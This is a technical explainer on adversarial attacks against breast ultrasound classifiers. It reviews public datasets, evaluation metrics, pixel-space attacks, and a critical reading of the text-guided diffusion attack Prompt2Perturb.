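# Adversarial attacks on breast ultrasound classifiers with text-guided diffusion models

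## Breast ultrasound classifiers and adversarial examples

In a breast ultrasound, a hand-held probe sends high-frequency sound into the breast and a scanner builds an image from the echoes. Doctors use it alongside mammography, especially in women with dense breast tissue, to help decide whether a lump needs a biopsy. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to classify these images as benign or malignant. Like other image classifiers, these networks can give the wrong answer when someone alters an image slightly in the right way, even though a person would still classify it correctly. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

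Most methods for making adversarial examples compute a small change for every pixel and add it to the image. A newer family uses an image generator. *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, by Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues (2025), adjusts the text input to a diffusion model, which turns noise into images, until the model reproduces a breast scan in a form that a classifier gets wrong. How much this matters depends partly on the images and on how well the classifiers perform without an attack.

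### What the image shows and what a classifier returns

In a B-mode (brightness-mode) image, the grey level of each pixel shows how strong the echo was from one small spot of tissue. Fluid reflects almost nothing and appears black, while boundaries between tissues appear bright. A fine grain called speckle covers the whole image. It arises when echoes from many structures too small to resolve interfere with one another. Speckle looks like random noise, and its pattern shifts when the probe moves a little.

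Radiologists judge a breast lesion by its shape, margin, orientation, internal echo texture, and the shadow or brightening behind it. An irregular outline, a blurred margin and an uneven interior raise suspicion. Radiologists summarise their judgement on the BI-RADS scale. Category 4 of this scale is very wide, and *Ultrasound-based breast nodule malignancy diagnosis using CNN enhanced by knowledge distillation* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of category 4 lesions that prove malignant as anywhere from 2% to 95%.

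Readings vary because the person holding the probe chooses its position and angle, the scanner settings and when to freeze the image, and because manufacturers process echoes differently. The images in *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification* came from a single centre, where 41 radiologists acquired them on 19 machines from seven manufacturers. Doctors also interpret the same images differently. When Hu and colleagues had doctors classify the same set of images, residents were 68% accurate, attending physicians 76% and chief physicians 84%. Training reduces these differences but does not eliminate them. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists who had attended a joint training session agreed with one another at kappa values of 0.64 to 0.83, where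 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A classifier takes the image, usually shrunk to a fixed size such as 224 × 224 pixels, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. With only two classes, the classifier predicts malignant whenever the malignancy probability reaches 0.5, so an attacker only needs to move that probability across 0.5 to change the prediction.

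### Accuracy at other hospitals

Classifiers do much better on images that resemble their training data than on images from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues trained eight networks on scans from three hospitals in Hebei, China, and averaged their outputs. On new patients from the same hospitals, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.953, meaning it ranked a random malignant image above a random benign one about 95% of the time. At two other hospitals, the AUROC was 0.809 and 0.803. Sensitivity, the share of malignant images that the ensemble flagged, fell from 87% at the original hospitals to 67% and 62% at the other two.

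Some of that fall probably reflects harder cases, since the outside images came from a screening programme and the original ones from diagnostic clinics. The five radiologists also did worse on the outside images, with a mean AUROC of 0.919 on the internal cases and 0.751 and 0.670 on the external ones. Still, the ensemble misses about a third of malignant images without any attack, and the damage from an attack has to be measured against that baseline.

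Hu and colleagues report a better result. Their network correctly classified 92.6% of 503 images from Zhejiang Cancer Hospital, none of which were used in training, with an AUROC of 0.956. However, experienced physicians had selected the images retrospectively, and 48% showed cancer, a higher proportion than any screening clinic sees. Accuracy dropped to 81% on the 31 images with lesions that were both small and faint.

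In a broader test, *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* (Wang, 2026) trained two standard networks on each of four public datasets and tested them on the other three. Mean AUROC was 0.801 within a dataset and 0.719 across datasets. Individual pairings ranged from 0.513, which is close to chance, to 0.905. Cropping the image to the lesion raised the cross-dataset AUROC of one network, a vision transformer, from 0.666 to 0.805, presumably because the crop removes on-screen markings and surrounding tissue that differ between sources.

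A classifier with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. *Whole-lesion-aware network based on freehand ultrasound video for breast cancer assessment*, a prospective multicentre study from 2025, tested a network that analyses ultrasound video. On external patients, the network detected 97.4% of cancers with an AUROC of 0.90, but it correctly classified only 49.3% of benign lesions. General-purpose models with no training for the task do far worse. *Can Multimodal Decision Models Classify Breast Ultrasound Images?* (Tran, Tran and Ha, 2026) tested two such models on 1,875 Brazilian scans. The best configuration classified 51.6% correctly, while answering "benign" every time would have scored 67.6%.

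### The public datasets

Hospitals rarely release patient images, so most published attacks on breast ultrasound classifiers rely on a few public datasets. Medghalchi and colleagues used three of them.

| Dataset | Images | Patients | Normal | Benign | Malignant | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | 780 | 600 | 133 | 437 | 210 | Baheya Hospital, Egypt |
| BUS-BRA | 1,875 | 1,064 | none | 1,268 | 607 | National Institute of Cancer, Rio de Janeiro; four scanners |
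| UDIAT | 163 | 163 | none | 110 | 53 | UDIAT Diagnostic Centre, Sabadell, Spain; one Siemens scanner |

BUSI is the most widely used of the three and has the most faults. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, warned that its inconsistencies could affect the results of studies that use it. *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis* reports that more than 40% of the images have significant defects: duplicates (some with conflicting diagnoses), pictures of the armpit, and measurement markers left on the scan. Counts of the duplicates depend on the search method. *Deep Learning for Describing Breast Ultrasound Images with BI-RADS Terms* used an image-matching algorithm and found 150 images with a near-identical copy, eight of which had a different class label from their copy. The YOLO study removed 125 duplicates and 65 other faulty images,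 leaving 457 of the 647 images that show a lesion.

If one copy of a duplicated image is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the classifier has been trained on a copy of a test image, so its accuracy looks better than it is. If the two copies have opposite labels, it is also unclear whether an attack has succeeded, because an experiment may count a flipped prediction as a success when the dataset itself gives both labels for the same image.

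BUS-BRA is cleaner, and a biopsy confirmed every tumour in it, but many patients contributed more than one image. Having images of the same tumour in both the training and test sets is nearly as bad as having duplicates, so all of a patient's images need to be in the same set. *Frequency response compensation to optimize pretrained deep learning models* describes such a split, with 722 benign and 342 malignant patients. Wang set out to do the same, but the benchmark lists 1,875 patient identifiers for BUS-BRA, one per image, although the dataset has only 1,064 patients. Splitting by those identifiers could hardly have kept each patient's images together, so inflated internal scores may explain some of the gap between Wang's internal and external results.

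UDIAT has one image per patient, so it carries little risk of leakage, but it is tiny. Researchers usually divide such a set into five parts and test on each in turn, which leaves about 33 images per test, about 11 of them malignant. Changing the prediction for one malignant image then moves sensitivity in that part by 9 percentage points. Pooling the parts helps, but the estimate remains imprecise. A classifier that finds 48 of the 53 cancers has a sensitivity of 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 80% to 96%. Differences of a few points between two attacks on UDIAT therefore mean very little. The labels also differ slightly between papers, since Tran and colleagues count 109 benign and 54 malignant images where others count 110 and 53.

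A few hundred scans are too few to train a deep network from scratch, so researchers take one already trained on millions of everyday photographs and fine-tune it on the scans. Medghalchi and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that this practice makes medical networks more vulnerable to attack. Results on such networks are only weak evidence about a commercial product whose maker had far more scans to train on.

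### What counts as an attack

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual formal definition. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change to the image, d measures the distance between images, and ε is the perturbation budget. In most work, d is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A budget of 5/255 then allows each pixel to change by up to five of the 255 steps between black and white in an 8-bit image.

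An adversarial example must have the same correct answer as the original input, and the formula uses a distance limit as a proxy for this condition. The proxy works well for photographs of cats, because a change of a few grey levels never turns a cat into a dog. In a breast scan, however, the diagnosis may depend on a faint margin, so a small change could alter it. Label preservation means that a competent clinician would still give the altered image its original diagnosis, and only a clinician can establish this.

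An attacker may want a classifier to label a malignant image "benign", which means a missed cancer and delayed treatment, or to label a benign image "malignant", a false alarm that may lead to an unneeded biopsy or a fraudulent insurance claim. Targeted attacks aim for a chosen class, while untargeted attacks accept any wrong class. These are equivalent when there are only two classes, but the distinction matters on BUSI, which also has a class of normal images. There, an untargeted attack that changes a benign lesion's label to "normal" counts as much as one that hides a cancer.

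Attackers also differ in their access to the target network. In a white-box attack, they have the network and its parameters, so they can compute exactly how its output responds to every pixel. In a black-box attack, they see only its outputs, or nothing at all. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network frequently fools another trained for the same task, and this narrows the gap between the two settings. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use this to defend the white-box assumption as realistic. An attacker with only query access can train a substitute network, attack it and send the result to the real target. How well this works for breast ultrasound must be tested experimentally.

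### Three pixel-space attacks

Training a neural network relies on a loss J, a number that is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability and high otherwise. Training calculates how J changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower J. A pixel-space attack instead holds the parameters fixed, calculates how J changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise J.

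The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The altered image is x′, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so each pixel changes by exactly ε, becoming brighter where that raises the loss and darker where brightening would lower it. The method takes little computation because it needs only one gradient calculation per image. Carlini and Wagner point out that its designers wanted speed and did not try to find the smallest change that works.

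Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form given by *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) ).

Here, k is the step number and α is the step size. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. PGD recomputes the gradient at each new image, so it can adjust to curvature in the loss, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. With enough well-chosen steps, PGD should do at least as well as FGSM for the same ε. If it does much worse in an experiment, researchers should check the attack settings before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

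Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push for an error, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack insists on the error and looks for the smallest change that causes it. In its most common version the attack searches for the w that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),  where  x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The first term is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The second measures how far the image still is from the attacker's goal, and f here is a penalty, no longer the classifier. Zᵢ is the logit for class i, and t is the class the attacker wants. If t is "benign" and the scan shows a cancer, f is the malignant logit minus the benign one. It is positive while the classifier still gives the right answer, zero at the boundary and negative once the classifier calls the cancer benign. The number κ sets how far beyond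 the boundary the attack keeps pushing, and a larger κ gives a more confident error. The constant c weighs the penalty against the size of the change, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how to find its value by binary search. The output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1 whatever w is, so the attack can use standard optimisers that cannot enforce such limits themselves.

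FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change to ε, so they are best judged by how often the classifier errs at a given ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no ε and, given enough computation, nearly always succeeds against an undefended network, so it is best judged by how large a change it needed. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore hard to compare unless the sizes of the changes are also reported.

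### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a simplified classifier computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, with one weight for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and converts the score into a malignancy probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, changing one pixel from black to white moves the score by only 0.001 on average.

Now let an attacker lower every pixel with a positive weight by 5/255 and raise every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each of the 50,176 changes pushes the score down. The total shift is

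50,176 × 0.001 × 5/255 ≈ 0.98.

A malignancy probability of 0.60 corresponds to a score of 0.41. Subtracting 0.98 gives −0.57, or a probability of 0.36. The prediction changes from malignant to benign, although no pixel changes by more than five grey levels.

The attack works because the changes all push the classifier's output in the same direction. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out. For weights of equal size, the typical shift would be 224 times smaller (the square root of 50,176), about 0.004, and the probability would stay at 0.60. A classifier that copes well with noisy scans may therefore still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks they trained on handwritten digits with added random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples.

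The value of 0.98 is an upper bound for this classifier because some of the changes to pixel values would have no effect. Ultrasound images contain large black areas, and a pixel that is already black cannot get darker.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this adding-up as the main explanation of adversarial examples. They argued that modern networks behave almost linearly because their designers built them that way to make training easier. The evidence is strong for truly linear classifiers. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a large budget of 0.25 raised a linear model's error from 1.6% to 99%. The explanation is incomplete for deep networks, many of which consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at their edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the pieces between an image and its adversarial version and found many, with more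 in the FGSM direction than in random ones, whereas the theory as stated implies that the two images share a single piece. This nonlinearity also explains PGD's advantage over FGSM, since in a perfectly linear network a single FGSM step would already be the best possible attack under a per-pixel budget. The worked example shows how small changes can accumulate, but a real network's response may be larger or smaller than the sum suggests.

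### Measures and their blind spots

Reports on attacks use two sets of numbers, one for the classifier's errors and one for the change to the image.

An attack's success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that it turns into errors. Images the classifier already got wrong are excluded, so a 95% success rate against a classifier with 90% accuracy leaves 4.5% of all images correctly classified, provided the earlier errors stay errors. The rate combines missed cancers and false alarms, and it doesn't measure how visible the changes are or whether the altered images still deserve their original labels.

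Sensitivity is the number of cancers found divided by the number present. A classifier can reach 100% by flagging everything, and one of the general-purpose models that Tran and colleagues tested came close to doing so: it caught 97.5% of the cancers in BUS-BRA and recognised 12.9% of the benign lesions. F1 guards against this by combining sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that really show cancer:

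F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The weakness of the F1 score is that it depends on how common cancer is in the test set. A classifier that labels every image malignant gets an F1 of 0.49 on BUS-BRA, where 32% of images are malignant, and 0.65 on the hospital set of Hu and colleagues, where 48% are. Some papers also average F1 over the classes, which gives a different value that is still called F1.

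AUROC does not depend on the classification threshold or the case mix, because it measures only how the classifier ranks the images. It can therefore completely hide an attack that preserves the ranking. If someone lowered the score of every image by 0.98, as in the worked example, AUROC would not change, but the scores of some cancers would fall below the 0.5 threshold. An attack that lowers the scores of malignant images and raises those of benign ones changes the ranking and can push AUROC far below 0.5.

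SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images in small windows and averages the results; identical images score 1. Because the average weights all regions equally, a change confined to the margin of a small lesion barely lowers the score, even though the diagnosis may depend on that margin. A harmless rearrangement of speckle across the whole scan lowers it considerably. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, with lower values meaning greater similarity. Its designers tuned it to human judgements about photographs, so a low LPIPS suggests that an ordinary viewer would find two scans similar, but not necessarily that a radiologist would interpret them the same way.

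FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares sets of images. It summarises each set by the mean and spread of about two thousand features from a network trained on photographs, then measures the distance between the summaries. A low value means the altered scans as a group resemble the originals as a group, but FID does not assess individual patients' images. It usually needs thousands of images to give a stable value. UDIAT has 163, far too few to estimate how two thousand features vary together, so FID values from that dataset are rough at best and not comparable with values from a larger one.

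Image quality scores depend on which images are scored as well as on the measure used. Medghalchi and colleagues calculated SSIM, LPIPS and FID only on the images that had fooled the classifier. An attack that succeeds on 20% of scans is therefore scored on a different set of images from one that succeeds on 95%. The weaker attack may score well partly because it succeeded only on scans that were already close to the decision boundary.

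## How a text-guided diffusion attack works

Prompt2Perturb, a text-guided diffusion attack, alters a breast scan through an image generator's text input instead of pixel by pixel. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to chest X-rays. Both attacks use Stable Diffusion, a public generator trained on captioned pictures from the web, and leave most of it unchanged.

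### The parts of a latent diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to predict the random noise added to an image. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new image emerges. This takes a lot of computation on full-size images, so a latent diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent.

An encoder, Enc, produces the latent, and a decoder, Dec, turns it back into an image:

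z₀ = Enc(x)  and  Dec(z₀) ≈ x.

Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of the image eightfold and keeps four numbers for each remaining position. This reduces a 224 × 224 colour image from 150,528 values to a latent of 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136. The decoder, trained on ordinary pictures, has to fill in detail that the latent cannot store. Speckle is such detail, so a rebuilt scan differs slightly from the original even without an attack.

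The next step mixes the latent with noise:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n.

Here n is random noise from a standard normal distribution. (Most papers write it as ε, but ε is the perturbation budget above.) The timestep t runs from 0 to 999. As t increases, ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and the latent goes from lightly noised to almost pure noise.

A denoising network called the U-Net then predicts the noise:

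n̂ = U(zₜ, t, e).

The third input, e, is the text embedding. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, and passes these lists through a network that combines information across the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the result has 77 positions with 768 numbers each. Training adjusts the U-Net to minimise the average of ‖n − n̂‖² over many images, captions, timesteps and noise samples. The caption helps most when noise hides nearly all of the image, because the network can estimate light noise almost entirely from the image itself.

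Putting n̂ in place of n in the noising equation and solving for z₀ gives a one-step estimate of the clean latent, which the decoder turns into an image:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n̂) / √ᾱₜ  and  x′ = Dec(ẑ₀).

This estimate is blurry when the noise is heavy, so ordinary image generation takes many small steps. A single step gives a sharp image when the noise is light, and Prompt2Perturb and the chest X-ray attack use only one step.

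### How much noise the attack adds

Medghalchi and colleagues restrict t to 50 or less. The amount of noise at a given t depends on the generator's schedule. In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the noise variance added at each step, β, rises from 0.00085 to 0.012 over 1,000 steps, with the values of √β evenly spaced. ᾱₜ is the product of the values of 1 − β up to step t. If they kept this schedule, the amounts of noise are as follows.

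| Timestep t | Signal, √ᾱₜ | Noise, √(1 − ᾱₜ) | Noise ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.991 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| 50 | 0.975 | 0.220 | 0.226 |
| 100 | 0.946 | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| 999 | 0.068 | 0.998 | 14.6 |

At t = 50, the latent keeps 97.5% of its original amplitude and gains noise of amplitude 0.22. The generator therefore receives a lightly noised version of the patient's scan and has very little left to generate.

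The last column shows how far the text can move the image. Substituting the noising equation into the one-step estimate gives

ẑ₀ − z₀ = √((1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ) · (n − n̂).

The rebuilt latent differs from the original only by the U-Net's error in predicting the noise, multiplied by the ratio in the last column. Since the text affects only the predicted noise n̂, the attack can work only by making the U-Net mispredict the noise in a way that misleads the classifier.

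Suppose one number in the latent is 0.80 and the noise at that position is −0.50. At t = 50, the noised value is 0.975 × 0.80 − 0.220 × 0.50 = 0.67. If the U-Net predicts −0.50, the estimate of the original value is exactly 0.80. If the altered text shifts the prediction to −0.30, the estimate becomes (0.67 + 0.220 × 0.30)/0.975 ≈ 0.755. An error of 0.20 in the predicted noise therefore moves the latent by 0.045. At t = 999, the same error would move it by 2.9.

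The limit on t therefore keeps the rebuilt scan near the original, but less strictly than the budget ε in FGSM or PGD, because Prompt2Perturb sets no maximum change per pixel. The prediction error has no cap, and the decoder can turn a small change in the latent into a larger one in some pixels.

### Prompt2Perturb step by step

For each scan, the attack runs 500 iterations. Each one goes through the same steps:

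1. The encoder compresses the scan into z₀. The program draws a random timestep up to 50 and fresh noise, and mixes them into the latent.
2. The text encoder turns a prompt of the form "ultrasound image of malignant tumor in breast" into an embedding. For other classes, the prompt has "benign" or "no" in place of "malignant".
3. The frozen U-Net predicts the noise, the one-step formula gives ẑ₀, and the frozen decoder produces a candidate image.
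4. The frozen classifier scores the candidate.
5. The program calculates how the loss changes with the parameters of the text encoder and adjusts only those.

"Frozen" means the parameters stay fixed. The gradient still has to pass backwards through the classifier, the decoder and the U-Net to reach the text encoder, so this is a white-box attack. After the last iteration, the program outputs the candidate with the smallest mean squared difference from the original scan.

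The loss has two parts:

L = −10¹⁰ · CE(f(x′), y) + mean((n − n̂)²).

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier f gives to the correct label y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Because CE has a minus sign in the loss, lowering the loss raises the cross-entropy and so lowers the correct label's probability. The cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack continues to lower this probability after the prediction has changed, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack stops at a margin set by κ.

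Medghalchi and colleagues include the second part to keep the altered image similar in meaning to the original. More exactly, this term penalises movement in latent space, because the equation for ẑ₀ − z₀ shows that the squared noise error at any given timestep is proportional to the squared distance between the rebuilt latent and the original.

With these weights, however, the penalty can hardly matter. The preprint by Medghalchi and colleagues clearly gives a factor of 10¹⁰, so the classifier term outweighs the penalty in almost any situation. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so the factor shifts the balance between the two terms rather than making the updates ten billion times larger. When Medghalchi and colleagues removed the penalty, the success rate and image measures barely changed, which also suggests it has little effect, although they show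 one scan in which it reduced streaks. The small timesteps and the final choice of candidate are probably the main reasons the image stays close to the original.

In their two-class chest X-ray experiments, Pal and colleagues use a different loss, minimising the cross-entropy towards the opposite label. If p is the probability of the correct label, the gradient at the classifier's output has size p in their version and 1 − p in Prompt2Perturb, the ultrasound attack. On an image that the classifier gets right with 99% confidence, their gradient starts at 0.99 and Prompt2Perturb's at 0.01. As the attack succeeds, their gradient shrinks and Prompt2Perturb's grows. AdamW evens out much of this difference in practice, but Prompt2Perturb is still more prone to overshoot. For images with several possible diseases, Pal and colleagues instead push away from the correct labels, as Prompt2Perturb does,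 and add a penalty based on the internal responses of VGG19, an image network.

### Reasons for the early timesteps

Medghalchi and colleagues keep t at 50 or less because early timesteps govern fine detail such as edges and texture, and because, they argue, changes to that detail resemble the variation that comes from a different transducer frequency or angle. Small timesteps do leave coarse shapes in place, since the light noise never hides them. The comparison with real scanning conditions has weaker support because they did not compare their altered scans with repeat scans of the same lesion at other settings, so it is unclear whether a scanner could produce these textures.

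The preprint described t ≤ 50 as the "later timesteps" and linked the early ones to coarse shapes, but the conference version describes the direction correctly. The confusion arises because generation runs backwards, from t = 999 down to 0, so the low timesteps come first when noise is added and last when it is removed.

The paper's other reason is speed, but the published algorithm does not match the measurements. Each iteration in Algorithm 1 draws one timestep and runs the U-Net once, so raising the limit from 50 to 100 should take no extra time. Yet the reported time per image was 98 seconds with a limit of 20, 178 with 50 and 280 with 100. The code presumably does more work when the limit is higher, for example by looping through the timesteps, but the listing does not show this.

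### The learned text is not readable

Prompt2Perturb keeps the words of its prompt the same from the first iteration to the last and changes the list of numbers that the text encoder produces from them. Nothing in the loss keeps this list near the embedding of any real sentence, so a reader could not inspect the result and find an instruction such as "blur the left margin". Despite its name and the description "driven by text instructions", the attack does not find a sentence that makes the generator disguise a cancer.

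*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack on image generators that optimises an embedding and then converts it back into a text prompt. Prompt2Perturb does not convert its embedding into text. Replacing the embedding with the nearest words would probably lose the effect, because the attack relies on exact numerical values and the words in a vocabulary correspond to only a limited set of embeddings.

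Medghalchi and colleagues also argue that clinical terms in the prompt help keep the images clinically accurate. They note that Stable Diffusion's vocabulary lacks the word "benign", and they present the optimisation as a way to work around such gaps. But they cite earlier work showing that the prompt barely changes the diffusion loss at low noise levels. The attack uses only those levels, so the choice of words probably adds little. The rebuilt scan looks like an ultrasound image mainly because almost all of its latent comes from a real scan.

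### Embeddings or the text encoder

The paper is inconsistent about what the attack changes. The abstract and list of contributions describe a method that updates text embeddings directly and needs no fine-tuning. But each iteration of Algorithm 1 ends by updating the text encoder, and in the accompanying text, the goal is to optimise that encoder. In the preprint that Medghalchi and colleagues posted in December 2024, the goal was to optimise tokens, and the printed algorithm had no update step. The conference version revised both passages, so it probably describes the experiments more accurately.

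The embedding of one prompt has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 123 million parameters. For a single image, the encoder's extra parameters don't let the attack produce anything it couldn't produce by setting the embedding directly, because the U-Net receives only the embedding. Changing the encoder does affect how the search proceeds and how much memory it needs.

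It matters more for the claim that the method avoids fine-tuning, because adjusting 123 million parameters for each scan fine-tunes one component, even though the much larger U-Net stays fixed. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to know whether the program restores the original text encoder before each new scan, since otherwise changes made for one patient carry over to the next. The listing covers a single image and includes no reset. Pal and colleagues describe a similar combination of a trainable text encoder and a learnable placeholder token, t, in the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology".

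### The missing check in the selection step

Algorithm 1 keeps any candidate that is closer to the original scan than every earlier one. It never checks whether the classifier got that candidate wrong.

Following this rule literally would usually defeat the attack, because it would tend to pick one of the most faithful copies of the scan, which the classifier is likely to get right. These copies come from the first few iterations, when the text encoder has barely changed, and from any iteration where the program draws a timestep near 0, which leaves almost no noise to mispredict.

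The experiments probably did not run this way, given the reported success rates of 74% to 98%. The code most likely discards unsuccessful candidates first. Pal and colleagues say explicitly that their version picks the closest image among those that fooled the classifier. The preprint's algorithm had no selection step and returned the last candidate, although the preprint's text described one. The printed listing also appears to be only a sketch, because it applies the classifier's brightness normalisation to the candidate before measuring the distance to the original. If that operation overwrites the candidate, the two images are on different scales.

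With the missing check in place, the attack can try up to 500 reconstructions of each scan, each with fresh noise, and succeeds if any one of them changes the classifier's label. Some scans near the decision boundary might change label through compression and noise alone. Repeating the 500 reconstructions with the text encoder unchanged would show how many, but Medghalchi and colleagues do not report this control. Their success rate therefore measures the combined effect of the learned text, the reconstruction and the repeated tries.

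### Other ways to attack through a generator

Several other attacks use generative models, and they differ in what they change. Most were designed for everyday photographs. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest, a hierarchical method called HAM.

| Attack | What it changes | Role of text |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-based attacks | The latent code from which the generator makes an image | None |
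| Diff-PGD | Pixels, with gradients that pass through a diffusion model | None |
| AdvDiffuser | The partly denoised image, between denoising steps | None |
| SD-NAE | The text embedding of a class name | Starts from a word, then becomes unreadable |
| Instruct2Attack | The latent, while the generator carries out an edit | A readable instruction |
| HAM | The latent, at every denoising step of the attack | None |
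| Prompt2Perturb | The text encoder, and through it the embedding | Starts from a sentence, then becomes unreadable |

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and the attacker searches for a code whose image misleads the classifier. Medghalchi and colleagues argue that changing this code tends to alter the image's content in ways people easily notice.

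Diff-PGD and AdvDiffuser both build PGD into a diffusion process to make the adversarial images look more natural. Diff-PGD passes the image through a short round of noising and denoising before the classifier scores it, which favours changes that survive denoising. AdvDiffuser makes its adversarial changes between denoising steps. Both methods change the image or its noisy version directly, whereas Prompt2Perturb can change the image only through the text input.

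SD-NAE is the method most similar to Prompt2Perturb, and Medghalchi and colleagues adapted their overview diagram from it. Both methods optimise a text embedding against a fixed classifier, but SD-NAE generates new images from noise. This works for photographs because anyone can confirm that a generated image shows a cat. A generated breast lesion belongs to no patient and has no biopsy result, so there is no true diagnosis to check the classifier against. Prompt2Perturb starts from a real scan, so it at least begins with a known label.

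Instruct2Attack takes a written editing instruction, such as one to change the colour of a truck, and searches over the latent for a version of the edit that the classifier gets wrong. The instruction itself stays fixed, although Medghalchi and colleagues describe the attack as optimising the prompt. They consider such edits poorly suited to medicine, where changing the content of an image can make it unrealistic. CoRPA, a related but more clinical attack, alters the medical concepts in a radiology report and generates an image to match.

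HAM departs furthest from the use of text. Earlier attacks such as ACA and DiffAttack first run the generator backwards to find a noisy latent that reproduces the image. They change this latent once and then let the denoising run to the end. Wang and colleagues argue that errors build up along the way and that text prompts add further distortion. HAM goes back 12 of 30 noising steps and then makes a change at each of the 12 steps on the way forward:

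ẑₜ = zₜ + sₜ · sign(Π(gₜ)).

Here gₜ is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the current latent, combined with the gradients from earlier steps. The projection Π removes the part of gₜ that points along the predicted noise, which would interfere with the denoising. (In PGD, Π instead enforces the pixel budget.) The step size sₜ shrinks as the noise fades. After each change, HAM adjusts the mean and spread of the latent to match those of the unattacked image at the same step. It then denoises using only the image's own features, without a prompt.

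In tests on everyday photographs, HAM used one standard network, ResNet-50, to make adversarial images, and nine other networks misclassified 66.6% of them on average. The rate was 60.4% for DiffAttack's images and 11.9% for unaltered ones. HAM's advantage depends on the network used to make the images. With Inception-v3, HAM reached 56.1% and the older ACA reached 62.3%.

Prompt2Perturb takes only one denoising step, so the criticism of accumulated errors does not apply to it. The concern about text is stronger, because the U-Net was trained on embeddings of real captions and the attack feeds it embeddings that no caption would produce. Pal and colleagues claim that their method keeps changes on the "diffusion manifold", the set of images that are plausible under the generator, but their equations do not guarantee this. The one-step estimate equals the original latent plus a scaled prediction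 error, and an unusual embedding can produce errors unlike any seen in training. Even if the equations did guarantee it, the manifold reflects what Stable Diffusion learned from web pictures, so an image on it may not be a plausible medical image.

### Breast ultrasound generators

Medghalchi and colleagues justify using a general-purpose generator by citing a lack of extensively trained medical ones, which they attribute to scarce data. This premise no longer holds for breast ultrasound.

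A month after their preprint appeared, *A Foundational Generative Model for Breast Ultrasound Image Analysis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented BUSGen, a diffusion model trained on 3.5 million breast ultrasound images. The images are frames from videos of 4,636 patients, so they are less varied than their number suggests, but this is still far more than any public dataset offers. Three radiologists tried to tell 50 generated images from 50 real ones. The one with 3 years of experience mistook 38 of the generated images for real and was right on 48% of all images, about the rate expected from guessing. The one with 11 years mistook 26 for real and was right on 68%. OncoBriefs' *A foundation generative model for breast ultrasound image analysis* (2026) summarises the later journal version, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

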